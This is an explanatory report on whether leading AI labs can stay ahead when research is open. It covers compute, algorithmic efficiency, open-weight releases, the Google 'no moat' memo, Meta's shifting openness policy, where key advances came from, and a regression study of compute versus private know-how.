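# Open research, shared discovery and whether leading AI and robotics labs can stay ahead

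## What a frontier lab, a lead and open research are

A frontier lab is a company whose AI models are at or very near the frontier, the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given date. The frontier moves quickly, so a company can be at it in spring and well behind by autumn. In December 2026 the clearest examples are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Open research is the practice of publishing methods, code, data or trained models so that outsiders can check the work and build on it. Frontier labs have benefited a good deal from it. Nearly all present language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Companies, universities and non-profit groups in many countries still publish their work, and some give away models that are close to the best. It is therefore unclear whether the leading labs can stay ahead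 in language models or in robotics, where developers train models to control machines.

### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. These numbers are the model's weights, or parameters, and a large model can have trillions of them. Developers set the weights by running examples through the network, and a training algorithm adjusts them a little whenever the output is wrong.

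The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers usually build a model. They first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and junk. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, which for text mostly means having it predict what comes next. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. Further training, called post-training, makes the base model useful. Developers may show it worked examples of the behaviour they want, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from people's judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Building a leading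 system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A lab with a good base model can build a better one from it without paying again for pretraining, the most expensive stage. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Moonshot made it by putting its July model, Kimi K3, through a large round of reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas and altering part of the network.

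Compute, data and algorithms all go into the result. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. More of it allows a bigger network and more examples, and labs pay heavily for it: Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. (That presumably includes running models for customers as well as training them.)

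The quality of data matters as much as its quantity. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, credits careful pruning and selection of data for the performance of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model. It had nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, a large commercial model, but performed comparably on several benchmarks, or standard tests. On a 2025 mathematics contest, however, Olmo 3 scored 78.1%, while every other model in the same chart scored above 91%.

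Algorithms are the recipe: the design of the network, the training procedure, the way of scoring outputs. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute. Researchers express it as a multiplier:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If a new method cuts the compute needed for some level of capability to a tenth, a lab with the same chips has ten times its old effective compute. The research group Epoch AI tracks these gains, and the best guess in its *The least understood driver of AI progress* is about tenfold a year, with a very wide 80% range of 2 to 50. The estimate also includes gains from better data, so "algorithmic" is a loose label for it. At the best guess, a capability that needed $100 million of computing last year would need about $10 million now, at the same chip prices, for anybody who knows the current methods.

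How much the gain helps a follower depends on that last condition, and may also depend on scale. In one comparison that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. These experiments were far smaller than labs' actual training runs. If the pattern holds at that larger scale, the same published idea gives a bigger efficiency gain to labs with more chips.

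Developers can also build a capable model with less compute through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation cannot directly push the frontier forward, because it needs a teacher that already exists. It can spread existing frontier capabilities, including those of models whose owners don't release the weights.

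### Degrees of openness

A lab can publish a paper about a model without releasing the model. The standard example is Flamingo, Google's 2022 model for images and text. Outsiders could read how it worked but could not use it. Such a paper gives readers the ideas, but they have to supply the chips and data and work out the many small decisions that papers leave out.

A closed model is one that people can use only through its developer's service or a licensed partner's. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, send it requests and get answers back, while the weights stay on computers that Anthropic or its partners control. A developer can also limit who may use the service. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding security flaws, only to customers it has approved.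 Even when a model is closed, its answers can be used to train a student model.

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, but usually not its training data or full code. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Calling such models open source, as people often do, overstates how open they are. Moonshot uses its own licence. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a company that sells the model as a service and bills more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name. The weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, and IT之家 calculated that even a heavily compressed version would need about 1.4 terabytes, which is far too much for a home computer to run.

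The most open developers release the code and data too. Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, argues that researchers can't see how a model was made from its final weights alone. At the end of November 2026 it released Olmicro, five small language models with code, training logs and copies saved at many points during training. A day later it released DR Tulu 2, a model that searches for material and writes research reports. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* links to the technical report, the weights, the code and the data. This kind of release is the most useful to a rival because it shows how to make the next model as well as how to run this one. However, DR Tulu 2 has only four billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion.

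Even a project that publishes everything it did can rest partly on work that only another company can inspect. Ai2 documents all the data behind its Olmo language models, but argmin's *Open and Shut* notes that Ai2's researchers generated some of the mathematics data with Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose training data is not public, and took some of the reasoning examples from OpenAI's closed GPT-4.

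### What "ahead" can mean

The word "lead" covers at least three different things, and arguments about who is winning often slide from one to another.

A lead usually means having the best public model. Analysts compare models with a capability index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) builds its index from four equally weighted parts: office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Epoch AI sets the weights with a statistical model. The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this method estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then gives each model the capability score that best fits all its results.

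These choices can change who comes first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points. On Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first in the last full week of November and Fable 5.2 was eighth, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). In September, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, two points above Anthropic's best public model at the time, but Anthropic's model was ahead on software engineering alone. It is safer to treat the three companies as a leading group than to single out whichever is first this month.

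A lab may also have a better model that it has not released. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April, though scaling01 cautions that the February version may not have been identical. Outsiders can measure a lab's public lead but mostly have to guess how large it is once unreleased models are counted. They should not always assume that those models widen the lead, because followers also hold models back, if only while they finish testing.

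Commercial position, meaning revenue, customers and market value, is separate from capability. Moonshot recently raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and hopes to reach $2 billion in annualised income by the end of 2026, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). That target is about a twentieth of Anthropic's current annualised spending on compute, though the two companies are months apart in capability. A company can also do well with models far behind the frontier if they are cheap enough. This report is about capability, public and private, and discusses money where it buys chips or people.

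### Lag and forward gap

People usually state a lead as a length of time. The lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two can differ, as an invented example shows.

Suppose lab A scored 110 on an index on 1 May and 130 on 1 September, the day lab B released a model that scored 110. B's lag is four months, because A was at 110 four months earlier. But B has been gaining only 2.5 points a month. At that rate it needs eight months to reach 130, so the forward gap is eight months. The forward gap is longer than the lag because A gained those 20 points at 5 points a month, twice B's rate.

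If B keeps to its pace, it will reach 130 on the following 1 May, when its lag will be eight months. A forward gap is therefore a forecast of a future lag, and it is uncertain because B's pace may change. If B speeds up to 10 points a month, the gap shrinks to two months. Closing the gap does not mean that B has caught up with A, which will be at 170 by 1 May if it also keeps to its pace.

The starting date matters for real figures too. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, scaling01 estimated that it lagged by about five months and projected that Chinese labs would match Mythos Preview between late December and early March. That is a gap of roughly nine to eleven months if counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, as scaling01 does, but about five to eight months if counted from July, when the follower's position was measured.

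A lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives Kimi K3.1 Pro a lag of 64 days on the day its weights came out and 93 days on 3 December, though neither lab's models had changed.

### The main developers in December 2026

| Developer | Base | A leading model | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|---|
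| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed service |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed service |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed service |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weights |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Weights |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | Weights |
| Amazon | US | Ergo | Weights |
| Ai2 (non-profit) | US | Olmo 3 | Weights, code and data |

Meta is a borderline frontier lab. Its Muse Wonder model tied for third place on Arena in late November, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* places the company, along with OpenAI and Google, between Anthropic and the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also make competitive models in China. The last column describes the model in each row, not the company's overall policy. OpenAI, for instance, released two open-weight models in August 2025.

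Universities and non-profit groups are far more numerous than this table suggests, but they build few of the largest models. By Stanford HAI's count, industry produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, and 59 notable models came from the United States and 35 from China. The count doesn't show who came up with the ideas behind the models. A company may be first to sell a capability whose key method came from a university group, a rival's paper or a former employee of another lab.

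Whether the leading labs can stay ahead therefore depends on who makes the advances and whether those who make them also benefit. It also depends on how long a lead lasts and whether the gap between the leader and its rivals tends to shrink or grow. Luck matters too. If a few experiments had gone differently, or a few researchers had taken other jobs, another company might now be in front.

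## The view that progress comes from many sources and no lead lasts

Some people think no lab can stay ahead for long, because the ideas behind AI come from too many people in too many places for any company to own. In their view, a lab may be first with a new method, but others soon learn it or work it out themselves, and the leader then has to find something new. People have used this view to warn an employer, to argue for giving models away, and to explain why strong models keep coming from Chinese companies that few people outside China had heard of.

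### The argument in steps

The argument begins with the fact that any number of labs can use the same training method at once, whereas two labs can't use the same chip at the same moment. The economist Paul Romer, in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), called goods that can be shared this way nonrival. When Google's researchers published the transformer, OpenAI could build its GPT models on it. Google could still use the design as much as it liked, but no longer had it to itself.

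The next step is that many groups search at once. Suppose a leading lab has a 20% chance of finding a certain improvement this year, and fifty smaller groups have a 2% chance each. If the small groups work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 0.64

Together, the small groups are therefore about three times as likely as the leader to find the improvement, although each one alone is only a tenth as likely. This depends heavily on the groups working independently. If all fifty read the same papers and try the same things in the same order, their combined chance is 2%, the same as one group's.

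Finally, a success shows rivals what is possible, so they waste less effort on directions that lead nowhere. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It kept the training method secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, with its weights and an account of how it had trained it. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), R1 briefly matched the top American model that February. (Rivals can also copy more directly, for instance through distillation.)

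This argument overlooks that the leader can use public ideas too. If the leader knows everything that is public and also has a few secrets, a new public method helps it and its followers alike, and it still has its secrets. Followers gain on it only when they learn those secrets or find them, or something as good, on their own. So the argument supports a limit on how long a lead based on ideas can last, and that limit depends on how fast secrets get out. It doesn't show that the lead will disappear, and it assumes that followers can afford the chips to use the ideas.

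### The Google memo

The best-known statement of this view is a memo headed "We have no moat", which a Google employee wrote for colleagues in 2023. (Investors call a lasting advantage over competitors a moat.) Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) named the author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, and dated the memo to early April. The leaked copy must be slightly later, because its timeline runs to 15 April.

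Sernau's evidence came from the previous seven weeks. Meta launched LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February, and somebody leaked the weights about a week later. By 12 March a programmer had the model running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. The next day Stanford released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and a programmer named Eric Wang published code that did this kind of training within hours on a single consumer graphics card. A group from several universities released Vicuna, which cost $300 to train, on 19 March. Berkeley's Koala followed on 3 April and cost $100. When Berkeley asked people to compare Koala with ChatGPT, they preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time.

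Sernau concluded that training and experimenting now took only "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". He also thought secrecy was futile because Google's researchers regularly left for other companies and took what they knew with them.

Much of this activity relied on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Microsoft researchers had published in 2021. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix of weights, W. LoRA leaves W alone, trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

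W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A 4,096-by-8 B and an 8-by-4,096 A together hold 65,536, which is 256 times fewer, so training them instead of W is much cheaper. People can also share B and A without sharing the whole model, and add one improvement on top of another. Sernau expected many people making such cheap improvements to overtake any lab that kept retraining giant models from scratch.

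That hasn't happened. He told Google that it should not expect to catch up with open source, but in December 2026 Google is one of the three leaders, all of which keep their best models closed. The weakness in his argument was already visible in his own timeline, where outside developers were doing only the last and cheapest stage of the work. Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala all started from a model that Meta had paid to pretrain, and Vicuna also learned from conversations people had with ChatGPT.

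The comparisons with ChatGPT also overrated models like Koala. In May 2023 several of Koala's own developers published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, which found that such models had learned ChatGPT's style far better than its abilities, and that human raters had mostly failed to notice.

Sernau was right on the narrower point that once weights are public, people adapt and compress them very quickly, in ways the original developer may not have tried.

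### Meta's case for open models, and its second thoughts

Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which was paying for the pretraining, argued for openness in his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024). Large companies had once built their own closed versions of Unix, but Linux, which was free and open to modification by anyone, eventually became the standard, and he expected AI to go the same way. Meta would lose little by giving away a model, he wrote, because competition was so strong that no model had much advantage over the next best, and because Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models. He also didn't think that closing models would keep them from China, since weights are easy to steal. He predicted that from 2025 Meta's Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry.

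They were not. Llama had a middling reception from users and in independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta's policy then changed several times:

- In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about which models it opened. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, reported that he gave the risks of superintelligence as the reason.
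- In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI division, and kept it closed, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot. Zuckerberg said that open models would follow.
- In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of small open models for laptops, along with a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg. It argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*.
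- On 12 October came the company's strongest models to date, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) offers through a paid service. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that the company wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary.
- Three days later Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and can run on two Apple desktop computers. The licence limits commercial use.

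Meta now seems to open a model when it has a better one to keep closed, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 essay's claim that the best model gives only a slight advantage. If that claim is right, Meta should lose very little by opening Muse Wonder. The company may be holding it back for safety, as Zuckerberg's 2025 statement would suggest, but it may also have decided that a lead matters more than he had claimed. Even the Glimmer models depend on closed work, because Meta distilled them from Muse Spark before it had opened any version of that model.

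Meta's experience also counts against a prediction in the Google memo. Sernau called Meta the one clear winner, because outsiders were improving its models for free and it could put their work into its products. Three years later Meta is at best on the edge of the leading group. Supporters of the view can reply that they would expect this, since Meta had a lead in open models and lost it. Its October announcement is titled *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), and the "US" is needed because Moonshot and other Chinese developers also make open models.

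### Many companies and many contributors

In China the same argument applies to companies. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the American frontier is largely a contest among three companies, while dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models. Some have unlikely origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips, and was in OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month.

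Gul doubts that one Chinese company will ever beat the American leaders at everything. He thinks several are more likely to each be ahead at something, as ByteDance has been with its video generator, Seedance. A country with so many developers can withstand the failure of one or two. Foreigners also find it harder to guess where the next strong model will come from.

Stanford HAI's counts support the contrast, though not quite the "dozens". OpenAI produced 20 notable models in 2025, Google 14 and Anthropic 7, together 41 of the American total of 59 (though some of Google's work is done in London). Alibaba, the most productive Chinese developer, made 11 of China's 35. The 20 organisations in Stanford HAI's chart include 11 from China and 8 from the United States.

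However, having more companies six months behind the leader doesn't by itself shorten the lead, though it makes it more likely that one of them will find something the leader has missed. OpenRouter's rankings are also weak evidence of capability, because customers there may choose a model for its price.

Far more people outside the companies now take part. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025, up from 1,549 in 2011. Most get no attention, but about 207,000 had at least ten stars, which users give to projects that interest them. Stanford HAI found that the American share of those projects fell from nearly 80% in 2011 to 32% in 2025, while Europe's reached 24% and China's 11%. The Chinese figure is probably too low, since many Chinese developers use other sites.

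Shayne Longpre, a researcher who studies where AI models and their training data come from, and his colleagues found something similar for models. They tracked the 200 most downloaded models each week on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, from 2020 to 2025. Google and Meta went from being the main developers to having a fairly small share of the downloads, and American developers as a whole lost ground to users with no stated affiliation. This is good evidence that control over the distribution of open models has spread, but much weaker evidence about who invents things, because an unaffiliated user's upload may be a compressed or slightly altered copy of a company's model.

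### Where thirteen advances came from

The view rests on the historical claim that the important ideas came from many places. The table gives the origins of thirteen advances behind current language models. It lists the authors' institutions at the time.

| Year | Advance | Authors | Institution | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Large convolutional network on graphics chips (AlexNet), which showed how well big neural networks could recognise images | Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton | University of Toronto | University |
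| 2014 | Attention, which lets a network pick out the relevant parts of its input | Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio | Université de Montréal; Jacobs University Bremen | University |
| 2014 | Adam, a training algorithm that sets the step size for each weight separately | Kingma and Ba | University of Amsterdam; University of Toronto | University |
| 2015 | Residual connections, which let signals bypass layers and make very deep networks trainable | He, Zhang, Ren and Sun | Microsoft Research, Beijing | Company |
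| 2017 | Sparse mixture of experts, which uses only part of a network for each piece of text | Shazeer and colleagues | Google; Jagiellonian University, Kraków | Company and university |
| 2017 | Reinforcement learning from human preferences, for tasks that are hard to score automatically | Christiano and colleagues | OpenAI; DeepMind | Non-profit (as OpenAI then was) and company |
| 2017 | The transformer | Vaswani and colleagues | Google; University of Toronto | Company and university |
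| 2020 | Scaling laws for language models, which predict the gain from more compute, data and parameters | Kaplan and colleagues | OpenAI; Johns Hopkins University | Company and university |
| 2021 | Rotary position embedding, which tells a transformer how far apart words are | Su and colleagues | Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen | Company |
| 2022 | FlashAttention, which cuts the memory that attention needs | Dao and colleagues | Stanford University; University at Buffalo | University |
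| 2024 | Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a cheaper form of reinforcement learning | Shao and colleagues | DeepSeek; Tsinghua and Peking Universities | Company and universities |
| 2024 | Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which shrinks a model's working memory | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Company |
| 2024 | Muon, a training algorithm that can replace Adam for most weights | Jordan and collaborators | None (a personal blog) | Individual |

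Four of these came from universities alone and one from an individual. The other eight involved companies, or OpenAI when it was still a non-profit, and four of those eight also had university authors. The authors worked in at least seven countries.

The advances also depend on one another. The transformer is the best-known idea to come out of Google, but its central mechanism, attention, came from Montreal. Its designers put residual connections, developed at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, around every layer and trained the model with Adam, an optimizer developed in Amsterdam and Toronto. No single company had developed all these ideas by 2017, and Google did not need to, because the other researchers had published theirs.

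Later work kept improving the same parts. Standard attention compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with every other, so for a text of 10,000 tokens it fills a table of 100 million scores. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit in a chip's fastest memory, and never stores the whole table. The answer is the same, but the memory needed grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. A model also keeps a record of every earlier token while it writes, and DeepSeek's MLA compresses this record. DeepSeek reported that the record was 93% smaller than in its own earlier model.

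GRPO is simple enough to show in full. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a reward, r. The training algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers to a mathematics problem earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the correct answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO saves a lot of memory and compute because it doesn't need the second network, often as large as the model itself, that the usual earlier method used to estimate how good each answer was. DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1.

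Muon, a training method, is the best example of an idea from outside the institutions. Keller Jordan developed it during a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight chips, and described it on his blog in December 2024. Within about two months, Moonshot had adapted it to much larger models and reported that Muon needed roughly half the compute of the standard method. Moonshot then used a version of it to train Kimi K2, an ancestor of its present models, and OpenAI hired Jordan.

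The recent entries seem to support the view especially well. Of the five since 2021, three are from China and none is from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The table is decent evidence that useful ideas still arise outside the leading labs, but it can't show what share of them do, because it includes only published methods. The three leaders could have found equally important methods in those years and kept them secret.

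### The same people and the richest labs

The thirteen advances were not independent discoveries, because some of the same people worked on more than one. Geoffrey Hinton co-wrote the AlexNet and mixture-of-experts papers. He also supervised both of his AlexNet co-authors and Jimmy Ba, who helped devise Adam. Noam Shazeer worked on both the mixture of experts and the transformer. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on both human preferences and scaling laws, then left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. Four of the thirteen advances have an author connected to the University of Toronto.

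This weakens the calculation about the fifty small groups, because people who learned from the same teachers tend to think the same problems are important, so their searches overlap. It also means that a company with enough money could hire much of the circle.

The best reply is that companies have done this but could not keep the people. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper have left Google at some point, several to start companies, although Shazeer later returned. A small circle whose members keep changing employers may spread ideas faster than a large number of strangers. The circle is not closed either, since rotary position embedding, GRPO, MLA and Muon all came from people with no obvious place in it.

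Anson Ho of Epoch AI raises the more serious objection that the most notable ideas came from labs with plenty of compute. The table partly supports this. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepMind produced five of the thirteen ideas, including the transformer and scaling laws, which may matter more than all the rest. Two more came from DeepSeek, which had far more chips than a university group, though fewer than its American rivals. The other six came from places with modest resources.

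It is less clear that the chips were the reason. The Toronto group trained AlexNet on two consumer graphics cards in under a week, and Google's researchers trained the larger version of the original transformer on eight chips in three and a half days. A well-funded university department could have afforded either run. Rich labs also offer high salaries, capable colleagues and freedom from teaching, any of which might explain why good ideas come from them. But the run a paper reports is only the last of many, and researchers with more chips can try and discard more ideas along the way. Finding scaling laws took many training runs at different sizes, which few universities could have paid for at the time.

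But even if Ho is right about where ideas begin, a rich lab's discovery may spread to other labs. Google had more compute than OpenAI when it invented the transformer, but OpenAI was first to turn the design into a product that drew worldwide attention. Other labs getting hold of an idea soon after its discovery is enough to support the view that no lead lasts.

### Papers, citations and models

National statistics cover far more research than any list of famous papers. They also give two very different pictures, depending on what one counts.

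| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of citations to AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the year's 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 35 | 59 |

These figures are from Stanford HAI. Europe published 11.1% of the papers and received 19.5% of the citations, but produced only two of the notable models. India published slightly more papers than the United States. All the shares of papers are too low because the database gives no country for 39% of them, and nobody knows how those papers would divide among countries.

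Two versions of the last row are in circulation. The edition that Stanford HAI published in April 2026 gave 50 notable models for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea, based on a copy of Epoch AI's database from 12 February. The revised edition gives 59, 35 and 8, based on a copy from 22 April, by which time Epoch AI had added more models from 2025. The AI Index web page has the revised figures for the United States and China, so those are the current ones, though they may well rise again. Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand, for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or frequent citation, so the list does not include every model.

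The trend in the 100 most cited papers supports this view. The United States contributed to 64 of them in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China's count rose from 33 to 41 and Australia's from 6 to 14. But American patents still receive more than half of all citations from later AI patents, partly because inventors everywhere tend to cite their own country's patents.

Universities and companies differ even more than countries do. In 2024, universities produced 68% of papers with known author affiliations, and companies produced 11%. Companies lead in notable models, however. Universities alone made only two of the 102 in 2025 and worked with companies on five more. The number of company papers among the 100 most cited also fell, from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024.

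The fall may reflect a change in what companies publish. It is so steep that this seems at least as likely as the other explanation, that universities are now the main source of new ideas and companies merely build with them. Citations are also an imperfect guide, because a survey of other people's work can collect thousands while a technique that cuts training costs by a tenth may get very few.

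### Research across borders

National totals also don't show how much of this work belongs to more than one country. Stanford HAI credits a paper once to each country where its authors have an affiliation. In 2024 the ten places in its chart of the 100 most cited papers had 155 credits in total. At most 15 of those went to Hong Kong, which the chart lists separately from mainland China, so even without Hong Kong the papers averaged at least 1.4 countries each. A few of the extra credits may come from single authors with posts in two countries, but most presumably come from collaboration across borders.

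Researchers have often moved between countries too. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, though the country of a first degree is only a rough guide to where someone was born. Six of the eight people who wrote the transformer paper were born outside the United States, according to Steven Levy's history of it in *Wired* (2024). So an advance made in the United States is often the work of people who grew up and studied elsewhere and still have colleagues there.

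According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. The United States still has more of them than any other country in the data, which exclude China. If the decline continues, more researchers who would once have gone to American labs will work elsewhere. Advances might then come from more places, but fewer people would carry ideas from one country to another.

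## The view that the lead goes to whoever has the most computing power

Some people expect the lead in AI to go to whoever has the most computing power, and to last as long as that advantage does. They accept that methods spread quickly, but note that a lab that learns a rival's methods still needs its own chips to use them. They reason that once every lab knows roughly the same methods, the labs differ mainly in how many chips they can use.

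Compute alone isn't enough to put a lab in the lead. Meta spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and is at best a borderline frontier lab. It is more plausible that no lab can stay at the frontier without roughly as much compute as its strongest rivals, however good its ideas.

### A study of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from private know-how. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they took the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and corrected it for lucky guesses. They estimated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. Then they fitted this equation:

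ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

- The left side is the log-odds of the score, y. A score of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Scores can't go above 100%, but log-odds have no ceiling, which makes a straight-line fit more reasonable.
- β is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute.
- The period term compares models from three stretches of time. It captures shared progress, meaning improvements that reached the whole field.
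- The developer term captures what a company gets out of its compute beyond what small developers get. This is the "secret sauce" of the title. Ten companies have their own term, and the rest fall into groups by size.
- The model term is whatever remains, such as a training run that went unusually well.

The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.789, or about 2.2. That would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to about 69%, or from 80% to about 90%.

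The other terms are easier to understand as amounts of compute. Models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, have log-odds 0.692 higher than otherwise similar models from the first, which ended in September 2023. To find how much extra compute would have given the same gain, divide by β and raise 10 to the result:

0.692 / 0.789 ≈ 0.877, and 10^0.877 ≈ 7.5

Shared progress was therefore worth about as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. By the same conversion, Nvidia and Microsoft got about 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Efficiency also varied among models from the same company. After allowing for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

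These factors are large, but compute varied even more. Models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. Their two main comparisons show why the frontier differs from the rest of the field:

| Source of change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
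|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best score rose from 30% to 85% while training compute rose about 5,000-fold, and the extra compute accounts for more than the whole gain. In the other comparison, performance hardly changed, but the compute needed to reach it fell to a fiftieth, and shared and private improvements contributed about equally. Know-how therefore had its largest effect in reducing the compute needed for modest models.

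### How far to trust the result

The data end in March 2025, and the main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which use extra compute when they answer. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, scale explained somewhat less of the progress at the frontier, but it was still the largest factor. Labs have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning, so progress may now depend even less on scale.

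OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the training compute of their large closed models. The study relies on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for 16 models. GPT-4.5 is central to the result for the frontier, and its figure of 10^27.6 calculations is uncertain.

When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without those estimates, DeepSeek V3 became the best model in the data, and compute was again the largest contributor. But they put V3's training compute at 10^25.8, or about 6 × 10^25, while Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives about 4 × 10^24 for R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3. The figures probably differ because V3 is a mixture of experts, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. The higher figure is consistent with counting all 671 billion. With Epoch AI's figure, and the other estimates unchanged,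 the extra compute between Llama 2 and V3 would add only about 0.5 to the log-odds, less than the 0.7 from shared progress. DeepSeek's low efficiency factor may come from the same problem.

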